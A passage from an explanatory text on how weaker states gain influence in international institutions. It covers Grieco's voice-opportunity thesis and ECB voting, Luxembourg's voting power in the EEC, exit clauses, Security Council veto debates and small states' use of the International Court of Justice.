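Grieco proposed the voice-opportunity thesis in *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme* (1995) and developed it in *State interests and institutional rule trajectories* (1996). According to the thesis, when states that share an interest in cooperating negotiate the rules of a common arrangement, the weaker partners, if they still have some influence, will press for rules that give them effective ways to voice their concerns. Their aim is to prevent the stronger partner from dominating them, or at least to soften its domination.

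Each condition narrows the claim. Without a shared interest, there is no arrangement to write rules for. A state with no influence can't get its demands into the text, and a state that arrives after the negotiation has to accept the existing rules. The voice must also be effective, so a right to make speeches that never change a decision would not count. The thesis is only about what weaker partners will seek, not whether they will succeed or whether the stronger partner will obey the rules afterwards.

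Grieco took the idea of voice from Hirschman, but students of power politics had made similar arguments before him. The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1976 that states use alliances to manage their partners as well as to oppose their enemies. A weaker ally may sign a treaty partly to gain a say in what the stronger one does, a point for which Grieco cites Schroeder. Leva, in *The Weaker Voice in Asymmetric Alliances*, later applied the idea to why weaker allies keep or end an alliance, with the end of the Anglo-Egyptian alliance in the early Cold War as one case.

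Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist of the post-war years, had come even closer in the 1958 edition of his textbook *Politics Among Nations*, where he described the Coal and Steel Community as a French attempt to limit and channel German power through a common institution. Grieco read the plan for a single currency as a later use of the same strategy.

### Following the Bundesbank

The European Monetary System, which began in 1979, kept its members' exchange rates within agreed limits. The obligations were mutual in principle, but in practice countries other than Germany did most of the adjusting. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had a reputation for keeping inflation low, so investors trusted the mark and other central banks tried to hold their currencies steady against it.

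Suppose the Bundesbank raises its interest rate from 5% to 8% to cool the German economy, while France has high unemployment and wants to keep its rate at 6%. Investors sell francs to buy marks, and the franc falls towards its limit. The French central bank can buy francs until its reserves run out. After that, the government must either match the German rate, which will probably raise unemployment, or devalue. A country can't combine free movement of money across its borders, a steady exchange rate and an interest rate of its own choosing. As the European Community removed its controls on capital, members that wanted steady exchange rates had to give up setting their own interest rates.

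France had felt this pressure in 1983, when financial constraints from abroad forced its government to adopt restrictive economic policies. Grieco cites the economists George Alogoskoufis and Christopher Martin, who thought the German authorities' aversion to inflation and external deficits may have been the ultimate outside limit on what Europe could do about unemployment.

Scholars dispute whether this amounts to German dominance. In *Explaining Europe's Monetary Union*, a survey of the research, Sadeh and Verdun (2009) reject the label because the Bundesbank did not try to lead and Germany could not coerce or punish other members. Statistical studies also found that Germany's money supply and those of its neighbours influenced each other. German interest rates probably determined other countries' rates only in certain periods, such as 1983 to 1986 and when governments were resetting exchange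 rates.

But a country can be dominant in Grieco's sense without meaning to be. The Bundesbank had obtained a letter allowing it to set aside its commitments to the system if they endangered price stability in Germany. It left other central banks to do most of the buying and selling that kept currencies within their limits, and it failed to rescue Italy in the crisis of September 1992 or France in July 1993. The other members depended on decisions that the Bundesbank, a purely German body, made for German reasons, and they had no vote in it.

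### One governor, one vote

A committee made up mainly of central bankers, under the European Commission's president Jacques Delors, published a plan for monetary union in April 1989. The governments agreed on the Maastricht Treaty in December 1991, and it came into force in November 1993. The treaty's statute for the new European Central Bank (ECB) gave each member country's central bank governor, whatever the country's size, one vote on the Governing Council, which sets interest rates. The six members of the ECB's Executive Board also have one vote each. Other countries had previously had to follow the Bundesbank, but when the union began in 1999 with eleven countries, the Bundesbank's president held one of the council's 17 votes.

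The best evidence for Grieco's thesis is that France and Italy chose monetary union when they could have tried to improve their position in other ways. Britain, for example, had proposed a "hard ECU", a common currency that would circulate alongside the national ones. A government that only wanted cheaper transactions or a more stable currency might have accepted that scheme, but the scheme would not have given France a say over the interest rates that Germany set.

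Germany also got much of what it wanted. The statute made the new bank independent, with price stability as its main goal, much as the Bundesbank would have wished. It also forbids governors to take instructions from their governments. France therefore gained a vote for the head of its central bank rather than for its president, on a council whose task German officials had largely approved in advance.

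Governors kept equal votes until 2015, when Lithuania became the nineteenth country to adopt the euro and the ECB began rotating voting rights so that a growing council could still reach decisions. The ECB's explanatory page, *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014, updated when Bulgaria joined in January 2026), describes how this works for the present 21 countries. Countries are ranked by the size of their economies and financial sectors. The top five, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, form one group, and the other 16 form another. The governors in each group share a fixed number of votes, which rotate monthly.

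| Members of the Governing Council | Number | Votes | Share of months with a vote | Share of all 21 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governors of the five highest-ranked countries | 5 | 4 | 4/5 = 80% | 19% |
| Governors of the other countries | 16 | 11 | 11/16 = 69% | 52% |
| Executive Board | 6 | 6 | 100% | 29% |

In any month, one governor from the large group and five from the other group have no vote. Over many years, a governor from the large group will vote in an average of 9.6 months a year, and one from the other group in 8.25. Single years can differ slightly. In 2025, when there were 20 countries, the ECB's schedule gave the Bundesbank's president a vote in ten months and the governors from Luxembourg and Malta a vote in eight.

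The change made small countries somewhat less equal, but they still have far more votes than their economies would justify. A small country's vote is worth on average 86% of a large one's (0.6875/0.8). The second group's 11 votes are a bare majority of the 21, so its governors could outvote Germany, France and the Executive Board together if they all agreed, which is unlikely with 16 countries. When a new country joins this group, only the others in it lose voting time. Bulgaria's entry lowered their share of voting months from 73% (11/15) to 69% and left the large group's share at 80%.

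Governors' votes have equal weight only on some questions. Baez Seara and Deyanova (2026) explain in *A new member at the table* that votes on the bank's capital and the division of its profits and losses are weighted by each national central bank's share of the paid-up capital. Bulgaria has paid in €105.9 million of the €9 billion total, which gives it about 1.2% of these votes. On interest rates, its governor has on average about 3.3% of the votes (0.6875/21). The voting rules thus favour small countries on monetary policy but not on the bank's own finances.

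### Why did Germany agree?

The thesis explains what France and Italy would want from the negotiation, but not why Germany, the country with influence to lose, would agree. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni considers Grieco's argument under-theorized for this reason. Grieco had suggested that German officials may have believed they could still protect price stability inside the union, or that they may have accepted less influence in exchange for a stronger European coalition against Japan. She replies that if the first explanation is right, the union hardly constrains Germany, and if the second is right, the reason for the union was an outside rival rather than a wish to restrain Germany.

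Her second objection is too demanding, because the parties to a bargain don't need the same motive. France could want the union in order to restrain Germany while Germany wanted it for another reason. Her first objection is more serious. If Germany expected the new bank to behave much as the Bundesbank had, it was giving up little (a small *c* in the compliance condition), and the equal votes restrained it less than they seem to.

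Another common explanation is that Germany gave up the mark so that its neighbours would accept its unification in 1990. Unification may have sped up the negotiations, but it can't have been the original reason for the plan for monetary union. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, point to growing agreement that the German commitment began months or even years before unification and did not weaken after it. The dates give this view some support, since the heads of government endorsed Delors's plan in June 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. Sadeh and Verdun report research by Kaltenthaler showing that France reminded German officials that, as an occupying power, it could delay unification, but they doubt that France could have prevented it.

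Andrew Moravcsik's own explanation is economic. He argues that governments pursue the interests of their most important producers, bargain hard over them and give up sovereignty only where they gain from it. German exporters wanted stable exchange rates with their main customers, and a strong mark made German goods expensive abroad. Grieco thought the voting rules were a large part of what France wanted, but Moravcsik and Nicolaïdis (1998), in *Federal Ideals and Constitutional Realities in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, describe the Community's major bargains as usually centred on trade or exchange rates, with changes to institutions "dragged in its wake".

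The difficulty for this view is that the expected gain was small. The European Commission itself estimated in 1990 that removing the costs of exchanging currencies would add only 0.4% to the members' output, and Denmark, Sweden and Britain later did well in the common market without the euro. German economic institutions did not push for the union either. The Bundesbank was wary from the start, and many German economists and voters were sceptical. In Kaltenthaler's account, support came mainly from the chancellor's office and the foreign ministry, which had seen monetary cooperation since the 1960s as a way to improve relations with neighbours, especially France. They overcame the Bundesbank and the finance ministry when they could persuade industry and the banks that a foreign-policy crisis was at stake.

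This is close to self-binding. Some German leaders were willing to share control of money because it reassured France, although they had protected the policy they cared about most. The economic account better explains why German business went along than why the chancellor's office wanted the union so much. But a country can accept an arrangement for several reasons, and nobody has found a way to measure how much each contributed.

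### Is the thesis still realist?

Legro and Moravcsik complained more generally that Grieco and other prominent realists were borrowing ideas from the theories they claimed to oppose. They held that a school of thought should be coherent and distinct from its rivals. Yet Grieco argued that weak states could use voting rights to take power away from a strong one, an idea that realists used to dismiss as legalism.

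They objected that Grieco's version lacks coherence because it allows power to determine institutions, institutions to determine power, or both to matter side by side. His assumptions allow a government facing a stronger neighbour to balance, submit or negotiate for votes. They also argued that his version lacks distinctiveness because he could explain German consent only by adding common gains or mistaken calculations. To explain why the promises were believable, they said, he had to assume that institutions make promises more credible, which Keohane and other institutionalists had been arguing for years.

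Legro and Moravcsik thank Grieco for "repeated, detailed corrections and rebuttals", so he evidently did not accept their reading. His 1995 article already contains part of a defence. It draws on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who let scientists keep the core of a theory and add new assumptions around it, provided that the additions led to new predictions that came true. Grieco could also cite Morgenthau as a leading realist who had reasoned the same way about coal and steel. But Legro and Moravcsik say that Morgenthau carefully separated the realist parts of his analysis from the rest, and that an author's reputation cannot make a theory coherent.

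They are probably right that the thesis belongs at least as much to the institutionalists as to the realists. That label doesn't matter to a small state choosing a strategy, but their charge that the theory fits any outcome does, because a government wants to know when asking for votes will work better than balancing or giving in. Grieco's conditions partly answer that question. His thesis would be weakened if influential weaker partners regularly helped to write rules without seeking a say, but France and Italy did seek one. He made no firm prediction about whether the votes would then restrain Germany, writing only that it would be of "intense interest" to see whether institutions or differences in power had more effect on European monetary affairs.

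### The vote and the debt crisis

The debt crisis that began in 2009 gave a partial answer. Several euro area governments could no longer borrow at rates they could afford, and Germany was the largest country they owed money to or needed help from. *Analyzing Inter-State Negotiations in the Eurozone Crisis and Beyond* (Frieden and Walter 2018) reviews studies of 47 reform proposals that governments negotiated during the crisis. One of the studies concluded that Germany did not dictate the terms, and Frieden and Walter note that a group of other countries sometimes took a harder line than Germany.

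However, these studies cover only proposals that reached negotiation. Frieden and Walter point out that the creditor countries shifted most of the cost of the crisis onto the debtors, and that thorough debt restructuring and a far-reaching redesign of the union were never formally negotiated. Another of the studies argues that France and Germany chose the options together and left the other states to take positions on what remained. If so, Germany could have lost many votes on the details and still got the settlement it preferred.

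Equal votes for central bank governors couldn't prevent this, because the governments were negotiating outside the central bank. Frieden and Walter explain each government's bargaining power in such talks by its outside option, meaning what it would get without an agreement, and by how long it can wait. A government that will run out of money in six weeks has to accept terms that a creditor can spend months discussing. The Maastricht Treaty had not made governments' outside options more equal.

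The voting rules mattered more inside the central bank. In September 2012 the Governing Council announced that it was prepared to buy the bonds of governments in difficulty, although the Bundesbank's president, Jens Weidmann, publicly opposed the plan. Under the old system no other country could have overruled the Bundesbank on this. Weaker countries had gained influence over a policy that Germans alone used to control, though they hadn't defeated Germany as a whole, since the German government tolerated the decision.

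The German Zollverein, a nineteenth-century customs union, suggests that votes can be a poor guide to influence. Prussia had half of the union's population and most of its wealth but, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes, only a quarter of the votes in the Customs Congress. She offers these figures as evidence that strong states accept less than their share of formal influence. Yet in 1866 Prussia had gone to war with several of its partners in the union and annexed some of them.

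### What about Luxembourg and Malta?

France and Italy are not small states. Keohane classed France as system-influencing, and Italy had one of the largest economies in the world when it signed the Maastricht Treaty. Both were weaker than Germany on monetary questions, and Grieco's thesis is about weaker partners like these. Their experience does not show that a much smaller country could have obtained the same rules.

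Sadeh and Verdun doubt that small states were crucial to monetary union. Once France and Germany had agreed, the others could join or stay out but could not stop it. Luxembourg at least took part in the negotiations, as a founding member of the Community. Malta adopted the euro in 2008, under rules that others had written before it joined the European Union.

Both still received a vote equal to Germany's. France wanted equal votes for its own reasons, and the rule of one vote per governor also benefited the smallest members. Keohane worried about such free riding, but here it helped small states because a larger country with a similar interest was willing to do most of the bargaining. Their position depended on that country's interest continuing to match theirs. The ECB's governors settled on rotation in December 2002, before Malta and most of the other new members had joined the European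 Union. When it took effect, France and Italy were in the group that votes more often.

Even so, a vote in most months is probably better than Malta's alternative, which was to keep its own currency and tie it to the euro. Sadeh and Verdun report that small states tend to fix their exchange rates and that the very smallest tend to give up their currencies altogether. With a fixed rate, Malta's interest rates would have followed the ECB's without a Maltese governor taking part in the decisions. Malta therefore gave up little real independence by joining, and it gained a seat on the ECB's Governing Council.

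Governors without a vote in a given month still attend and speak, and Baez Seara and Deyanova suggest this may matter as much as voting, since the Council normally decides by consensus. By Grieco's standard, the Maltese governor has an effective voice only if the governor's arguments sometimes change the decision. Consensus makes that hard to judge from outside, because a governor who persuaded the others and one who gave in both end up in the majority.

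## Which voting, veto and exit rules give weak members leverage?

In 1958 Luxembourg held one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community. Its vote could never change the result when the Council voted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive body. Luxembourg became the textbook example of the difference between holding votes and having voting power, which is how often a member's vote decides the outcome.

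### Luxembourg's one vote

The *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* gave Germany, France and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A Commission proposal needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11. That could never happen, because the other five countries all had even numbers of votes.

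For decisions that did not need a Commission proposal, the treaty required the same 12 votes, cast by at least four countries. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes together, but they still needed a smaller member to agree. If Belgium and the Netherlands both refused, they needed Luxembourg. Some other decisions required unanimity, so any one member could block them.

Six governments voting yes or no can produce 64 combinations of votes. The table shows how many of these combinations pass a measure and, for each country, how many of those it could have defeated by switching from yes to no.

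| Rule | Combinations that pass | Germany, France or Italy could defeat | Belgium or the Netherlands could defeat | Luxembourg could defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 votes | 14 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 votes and four countries | 13 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Luxembourg could defeat none of the passing combinations under the first rule, 8% of them under the second, which required four countries to agree, and all of them under unanimity. The four-country requirement also helped Belgium and the Netherlands, raising the proportion of passing combinations that each could defeat from 43% (6/14) to 54% (7/13).

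Unanimity gives every member the same power to block a proposal. With six members voting yes or no, only one of the 64 possible combinations of votes passes it. A small state can use its veto to keep what it has, but a great power can also veto any new rule that would restrain it.

Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, argues that textbooks exaggerate Luxembourg's weakness. Every member had a veto during a transition period that ran to the end of 1965. France boycotted the Council that year, partly over farm prices and the European Parliament's budgetary powers. Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, chaired the talks that ended the boycott in 1966. He proposed that when a decision would harm a member's vital interests, governments should keep negotiating until everyone could accept the result. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) note that this compromise in effect gave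 every member a veto until the mid-1980s.

Luxembourg had a formal veto before 1966 and an informal one afterwards, so the voting rule that made its vote worthless seldom applied without a veto alongside it. As with the equal votes at the European Central Bank, part of this protection came from a larger country. France had insisted on the informal veto for its own reasons.

Even under the formal rules, Luxembourg had some influence over Commission proposals, because the Council could amend them only unanimously. Luxembourg could stop the large countries from rewriting a proposal it liked, but not from passing one it disliked.

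Luxembourg had also belonged to an economic union with Belgium since the 1920s, and the two countries formed a wider one, called Benelux, with the Netherlands. Mayer calculates what would happen if the three chose a common position by majority and then cast all five of their votes together. The bloc would decide the result whenever exactly two of the three large countries were in favour, which happens in 3 of the 8 possible combinations of their votes. Luxembourg would decide the bloc's position whenever Belgium and the Netherlands disagreed, which is half of the time if each is equally likely to vote either way. Luxembourg's chance of deciding the result would then be 3/8 × 1/2, or about 19%, compared with zero when the three vote separately.

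By this measure, Belgium and the Netherlands lose nothing by forming the bloc, since each decides the result 19% of the time either way. Another common measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, assumes that countries join the yes side one at a time in random order and counts how often each completes the majority. On this index, however, Belgium and the Netherlands each fall from 15% to 10% when they form the bloc, and Luxembourg rises from zero to 10%.

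In exchange for this influence, Luxembourg would have to vote against its own wishes whenever its two partners agreed on a different position. This is a small version of the dilution that Keohane described, and it is probably bearable with only two partners. However, the calculation assumes that the three always voted as a bloc. Mayer's historical evidence shows that they cooperated closely, as in the joint memorandum of 1955 that led to talks on founding the Community, but not that they always voted together.

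### Why a right to leave can help a member who stays

A small state without a veto may still be able to limit what the majority does to it by threatening to leave. Many founding treaties have an exit clause, which lets a member withdraw lawfully, usually after giving notice. In *Insuring the Weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024) argue that weak states ask for a veto or an exit right as protection against stronger members, and that either one can replace the other.

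The working-paper version of *Insuring the weak* models the bargain. Suppose an organization's first policies are worth 5 to a small state, and the state would lose 3 through legal disputes, disrupted business and a damaged reputation if it left without a legal right to do so. Once the organization exists, the larger members can change its policies by vote, and the small state loses whatever they gain from a change.

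Without a veto or an exit right, the small state will accept losses of up to 8, because up to that point staying is no worse than leaving. The larger members therefore take 8, which leaves the small state with −3, worse than if it had never joined. If it can leave freely, they can take only 5 before it leaves, and it ends up with 0. With a veto, it keeps the full 5.

A government that foresees this will refuse to join without some protection. The larger members would rather offer it an exit right than a veto, because an exit right lets them keep more of the gains. An exit right improves the small state's outside option but does not oblige the larger members to give it more than that option is worth. Daßler and his co-authors expect real organizations to treat their weak members somewhat better than this, because large members follow norms of fairness to some extent and do not know exactly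 how much a small one will tolerate.

In the model, no member leaves, because the larger members stop just short of driving the small state out. An exit clause may therefore protect a small state even if no one has used it.

Governments struck such a bargain in 1944, when they met at Bretton Woods to design the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crises. The Western powers wanted votes weighted in their favour, and weaker countries feared that those powers would later change the Fund's policies at their expense. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by Daßler and colleagues, recounts that the Fund needed wide membership to keep the world's finances stable, and that the Western powers agreed to an exit clause. An adviser to the US State Department wrote that small nations' ability to withdraw "acts as a brake upon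 any inclination" of the larger ones to use their votes without restraint.

The adviser's government wanted small nations to accept the arrangement, so he had a reason to make it sound safe. The Fund survived the departures of Poland in 1950, Cuba in 1964 and Indonesia in 1965. A threat to leave is strongest when many weak members might leave together, or when the organization needs one of them in particular. It weakens after the founding, once a small state depends on the organization's loans.

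### What 264 founding treaties show

Daßler and his co-authors tested whether the pattern was general by comparing the founding treaties of organizations created between 1945 and 2005. They recorded the decision-making rules in each treaty and whether it had an exit clause. The working paper, which covers 1944 to 2014, gives the underlying counts for 264 organizations, and its percentages match the published ones.

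| How the organization takes decisions | Organizations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote per state | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

Exit clauses are most common in organizations that give large states extra votes and least common in those that give every member a veto. The IMF and the World Bank, which give large states extra votes, both have exit clauses. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations decides unanimously, and its founding treaty has no exit clause.

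The working paper also uses logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate how the probability of an exit clause varies with the voting rule and several other factors. These include how unequal the members were in material power, how differently they voted in the UN General Assembly, and whether the organization dealt with trade, finance or security. After accounting for these factors, the estimated probability of an exit clause is about 40% under unanimity and almost 70% under the other voting rules. Greater inequality among the founders also makes a clause more likely, as the theory predicts. However, the regression with all the factors covers only 171 of the 264 organizations.

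Daßler and his co-authors say that their hypothesis is not causal. Founders choose the voting rule and the exit clause at the same time, and both may depend on something the data don't capture, such as how much each state expects to gain. A treaty's text also doesn't show who asked for the exit clause. In an organization where each state has one vote, a great power may want a way out because it fears that a majority of small states will spend its money. This could explain some of the difference between 41% and 57%. It explains the 77% less well, because under weighted voting the great power has less to fear from the majority.

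Huysmans (2018), in *Heterogeneity, Vetoes, and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, traces Article 50, which lets members leave the European Union, to bargaining that took place as the Union prepared to admit countries from eastern Europe. Members had by then given up most of their vetoes, and the newcomers wanted protection against later changes in policy. But it was Britain, one of the largest members, that eventually used the article. Great powers can also use an exit clause written for weak states, and they are much harder for an organization to replace.

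### Do small states get their way in the European Union?

Most members of the European Union no longer have a veto over most of its legislation, so it is a good place to study influence that doesn't depend on one. Researchers can compare what each government wanted from a proposed law with what the final law contained. Golub's *How the European Union does not work* makes this comparison, giving more weight to the issues each government cared about most. It found no support for the common beliefs that no member consistently does better than the others and that large members tend to beat small ones.

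According to the University of Reading, where Golub worked, France, Italy and Germany did especially poorly, while Ireland, Luxembourg, Austria and the Nordic countries did particularly well. Britain was the only large member that did as well as they did. The data came from 1999 to 2001, before the eastern enlargement. Other research found smaller differences. Bailer concluded in 2004 that every member sometimes wins and sometimes loses, and Arregui and Thomson, using data from before and after the enlargement, found no clear winners.

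One possible explanation is that small states care about fewer issues. Suppose a small country cares about 3 of 20 proposals and gets its way on all of them, while a large country cares about all 20 and gets its way on 12. The small country's success rate is 100% and the large one's is 60%, but the large country has shaped four times as many laws. Golub accepts that small states benefit from concentrating on a few proposals and from avoiding extreme positions. But France and Germany still lagged considerably after he took both into account.

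*Far from dominating EU decision-making* (2013) reports little evidence that small states paid for their success in negotiating laws by contributing more to the Union's budget. The countries that did well in these negotiations were also likely to pay less than their fair share.

Brown (2013) replied that a law can end up close to Finland's position without much Finnish influence, because governments form their positions before the Council's negotiations begin. A Finnish minister may simply agree with the Commission's draft, while a German minister may have persuaded the Commission a year earlier to drop an unwelcome idea, which then never appears among the proposals that researchers compare. Golub's controls do not address this objection, and a study limited to the Council's negotiations probably cannot.

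Speaking more often does not seem to help either. Cross found, in research summarized by the LSE's European politics blog (2013), that governments that intervened more often in Council negotiations tended to get outcomes further from what they had wanted. He took the interventions as a sign of discontent, since a government that is getting its way has little reason to intervene. How often a small state speaks is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

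Formal votes may matter less than the tables above imply. Häge points out in *Bargaining power in informal decision-making in the Council of the European Union* that national officials do most of the negotiating in working parties and committees, where they follow unwritten rules. The voting rule can still affect what they concede, because a diplomat who knows that the others already have a majority has less reason to hold out. But a small state with a well-prepared official in the right committee may achieve more than its share of the votes suggests.

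Small members' success in the Council is also weak evidence that they restrain large ones. Panke, in *The Influence of Small States in the EU*, notes that small and large members hardly ever form opposing camps, except over institutional questions such as voting rights. On most laws a small state has large allies. When Finland and Germany defeat France and Ireland, Finland owes its success partly to Germany.

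### Other strategies of the weak

In their 2024 introduction to a journal issue on weak states, Snidal and colleagues discuss votes, vetoes and exit rights among other tactics. They ask what a state with few resources can do with each of the four kinds of power that Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall distinguished in 2005.

Compulsory power is direct pressure on another state. Weak states can build it by forming coalitions, as the oil exporters did in OPEC, or by linking one issue to another. Djibouti, which has little to bargain with except its valuable location, has obtained large payments from France, the United States, Japan and China for hosting their military bases.

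A weak state can rely on rules that treat members equally, try to change unequal rules, turn to a friendlier organization, or threaten to leave. Morse and Coggins found that weaker countries also sometimes skip contested votes in the UN General Assembly when rival great powers are both pressing them for support. Hardly anyone notices an absence, whereas an abstention is public and may annoy both sides.

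Productive power comes from shaping what others regard as normal or legitimate. In the 1960s and 1970s, African, Caribbean and Pacific governments appealed to sovereignty and non-interference to keep a human rights suspension clause out of their agreement with European countries. Weak states can use such arguments for bad purposes as well as good ones. Structural power depends on states' positions relative to one another. It usually changes slowly, though a government can improve its position by building diplomatic networks, as Cuba has by acting as a broker among UN members.

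Lugg's study of linked organizations shows that weak states can win concessions, though not necessarily control, by threatening to go elsewhere. Developing countries campaigned for a new economic development fund, known as SUNFED, at the United Nations, where they had a majority. Their campaign prompted the creation in 1960 of the International Development Association, which lends to poor countries on easy terms. But the new body was part of the World Bank, where votes are weighted towards the countries that supply the money, so rich countries kept control of the lending.

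The typology is useful as a list of tactics, but it doesn't show how often they work. Snidal and colleagues make no claim about how often states use each, and a journal issue about the power of the weak will naturally collect cases in which the weak had some success.

### Rules that give way in an emergency

A country asking the IMF for a loan during a crisis is in a very weak position. Ferry and Zeitz found that such countries were more likely to get a loan quickly and on favourable terms if they held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The usual reading is that these governments have something to trade, because great powers want their votes in the Council.

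It is less clear that this restrains a great power. If a borrower gets easier IMF terms for voting on the Security Council as a great power wishes, the great power has got the vote it wanted, partly at the expense of the IMF's members. The finding also raises the question of how a Security Council seat affects loan terms, since the IMF's voting rules don't mention one.

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Randall Stone sets out a theory of informal governance in which international organizations run on two sets of rules. The formal rules cover ordinary business and give weaker members more say than their resources would otherwise get them, which persuades them to take part. The informal rules let the most powerful member intervene when it thinks its vital interests are at stake. It can use its close contacts with the staff, its better information and the serious harm its exit would do to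 the organization.

Weak states tolerate these interventions because they are occasional and because the organization would be worth much less to them without the great power. The great power also has a reason to limit its interventions. If it interfered constantly, the other members would stop believing the formal rules mattered and would take part less, and it would lose the cooperation that made the organization useful.

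This fits the repeated game described earlier, in which a great power with a poor outside option would accept a single sacrifice of up to 45 to preserve an arrangement. If compliance required a sacrifice of 60 in a crisis, the great power would break the rules and the arrangement would end. In Stone's version, the organization lasts longer because the partners let the great power set the rules aside that once and continue the arrangement afterwards.

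This is a serious limitation for a small state, because it may well need the rule most during a great power's emergency. Stone's theory implies that formal votes can protect a small state on ordinary questions, such as budgets, appointments and routine loans, but will protect it least when a great power cares intensely about the outcome. Researchers who count only ordinary decisions will therefore tend to overestimate how well the rules bind great powers.

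One weakness of the theory is that a great power's interests are easiest to call vital after it has intervened, and a scholar who reasons this way can explain any outcome. A fair test has to identify the important cases beforehand, for example by which borrowers already received large amounts of a great power's aid. The Security Council finding helps because countries gain and lose the temporary seats on a schedule unrelated to their finances. But it can't show who asked the Fund's staff to be generous, or whether the staff acted without being asked.

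### Liechtenstein and the Security Council veto

The UN Security Council's formal rules allow the great powers to override the other members. A substantive resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat it by voting no. The other ten members are elected to two-year terms.

The method used for Luxembourg shows how unequal voting power is in the Security Council. If every member votes yes or no, a resolution passes in 848 combinations of votes. Each permanent member could defeat the resolution in all 848 by switching its vote to no. An elected member could do so in only 84, about 10%, because its switch matters only when the resolution has exactly nine votes.

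States outside the Security Council cannot vote there, but Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 inhabitants and no army, led an initiative to make vetoes politically harder to cast. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus in April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days, and that member goes to the top of the list of speakers. The member does not have to speak, and the Assembly cannot reverse the veto.

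The first debate under the new rule took place in June 2022, after China and Russia vetoed further sanctions on North Korea. Both countries explained their votes to the Assembly. The initiative thus gave small states a new and reliable opportunity to demand reasons for a veto, but no blocking power.

The debates have not ended the use of the veto. China, Russia and the United States have all cast vetoes since 2022, including several by the United States on the war in Gaza. Comparing the number of vetoes before and after the change wouldn't settle whether the debates have any effect, because that number also depends on which wars are going on and which drafts other members put to a vote. A case in which a permanent member abstained to avoid the debate would be more useful evidence, but a government that did so would have little reason to admit it.

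The United States co-sponsored Liechtenstein's initiative to require a debate after each veto. It gave up little by doing so, since a debate takes an afternoon and leaves the veto intact. Liechtenstein probably could not have won the same support for a proposal to limit the veto itself, because amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members.

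## Do great powers obey international courts when small states win?

A small state that cannot outvote a great power may still be able to sue it. The main court for such disputes is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. States of every size have an equal voice in its hearings. An analyst in JusticeInfo's *Is the ICJ the new “nuclear weapon” of small states?* notes that in February 2024 the Maldives, with just over 500,000 people, had as long to address the judges as China and the United States. The title comes from Lennart Meri, a former president of Estonia, who called international law the nuclear weapon of small states.

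Goldenziel, Blochberger and Granholm (2025), in *Weapon of the Weak*, built a dataset of international cases and found that weaker states increasingly challenge more powerful ones at the ICJ. But the court has no police to enforce its rulings, so a small state can win its case and still get nothing.

### Getting a great power into court

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. They can agree to submit an existing dispute, or they may already have joined one of the hundreds of treaties that send disputes about their meaning to the Court. Each may also have declared in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any state that has done the same. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, count 74 states with such declarations.

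Small states depend heavily on consent given in advance, because a great power has little reason to accept a case once it knows what the case is about. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, reports that states had filed 105 cases by December 2004. The two sides had agreed to submit the dispute in only 19 of them, while 75 relied on an earlier treaty or declaration. Great powers have mostly avoided general declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction. In 2005 Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council with such a declaration, which had significant exceptions.

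The Court's judgment binds only the two parties to the case. Because a case can take years, the judges may also order binding provisional measures to protect the parties' rights in the meantime. The Court can also give an advisory opinion in answer to a legal question from a UN body, usually the General Assembly. No state is a defendant, so none has to consent, but the opinion isn't binding. A small state can therefore use an advisory opinion to get around a great power's refusal to be sued, if it can persuade a majority of the Assembly to ask the question.

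When a state ignores a judgment, the UN Charter allows the winner to turn to the Security Council, which may take measures to enforce it. The Council has never done so. Any permanent member can veto such measures, even if it lost the case. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully, but not from votes on enforcing a judgment.

States that join the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea agree in advance to compulsory settlement of disputes about the treaty, normally by a tribunal of arbitrators, although they may exclude some subjects, such as sea boundaries. A tribunal can proceed even if the defendant does not take part.

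### Two refusals

In the early 1980s the United States armed and financed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice in 1984. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost on that point and stopped taking part. In June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation.

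The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in favor of Nicaragua and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. It had already withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In 1990 Nicaraguans elected a government that wanted good relations with Washington. That government dropped the claim for compensation in 1991, and the United States never paid. Nicaragua had almost nothing that Washington needed and could not punish it for refusing, so the judgment put little added pressure on the United States to comply.

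The Philippines sued China in 2013. With more than 100 million people, it is not a small state, but it is far weaker than China. China claimed rights over most of the South China Sea, inside the nine-dash line. In 2006 it had excluded disputes over sea boundaries from compulsory settlement under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and the Convention doesn't cover the ownership of islands. The Philippines' lawyers therefore didn't ask for a ruling on either issue.

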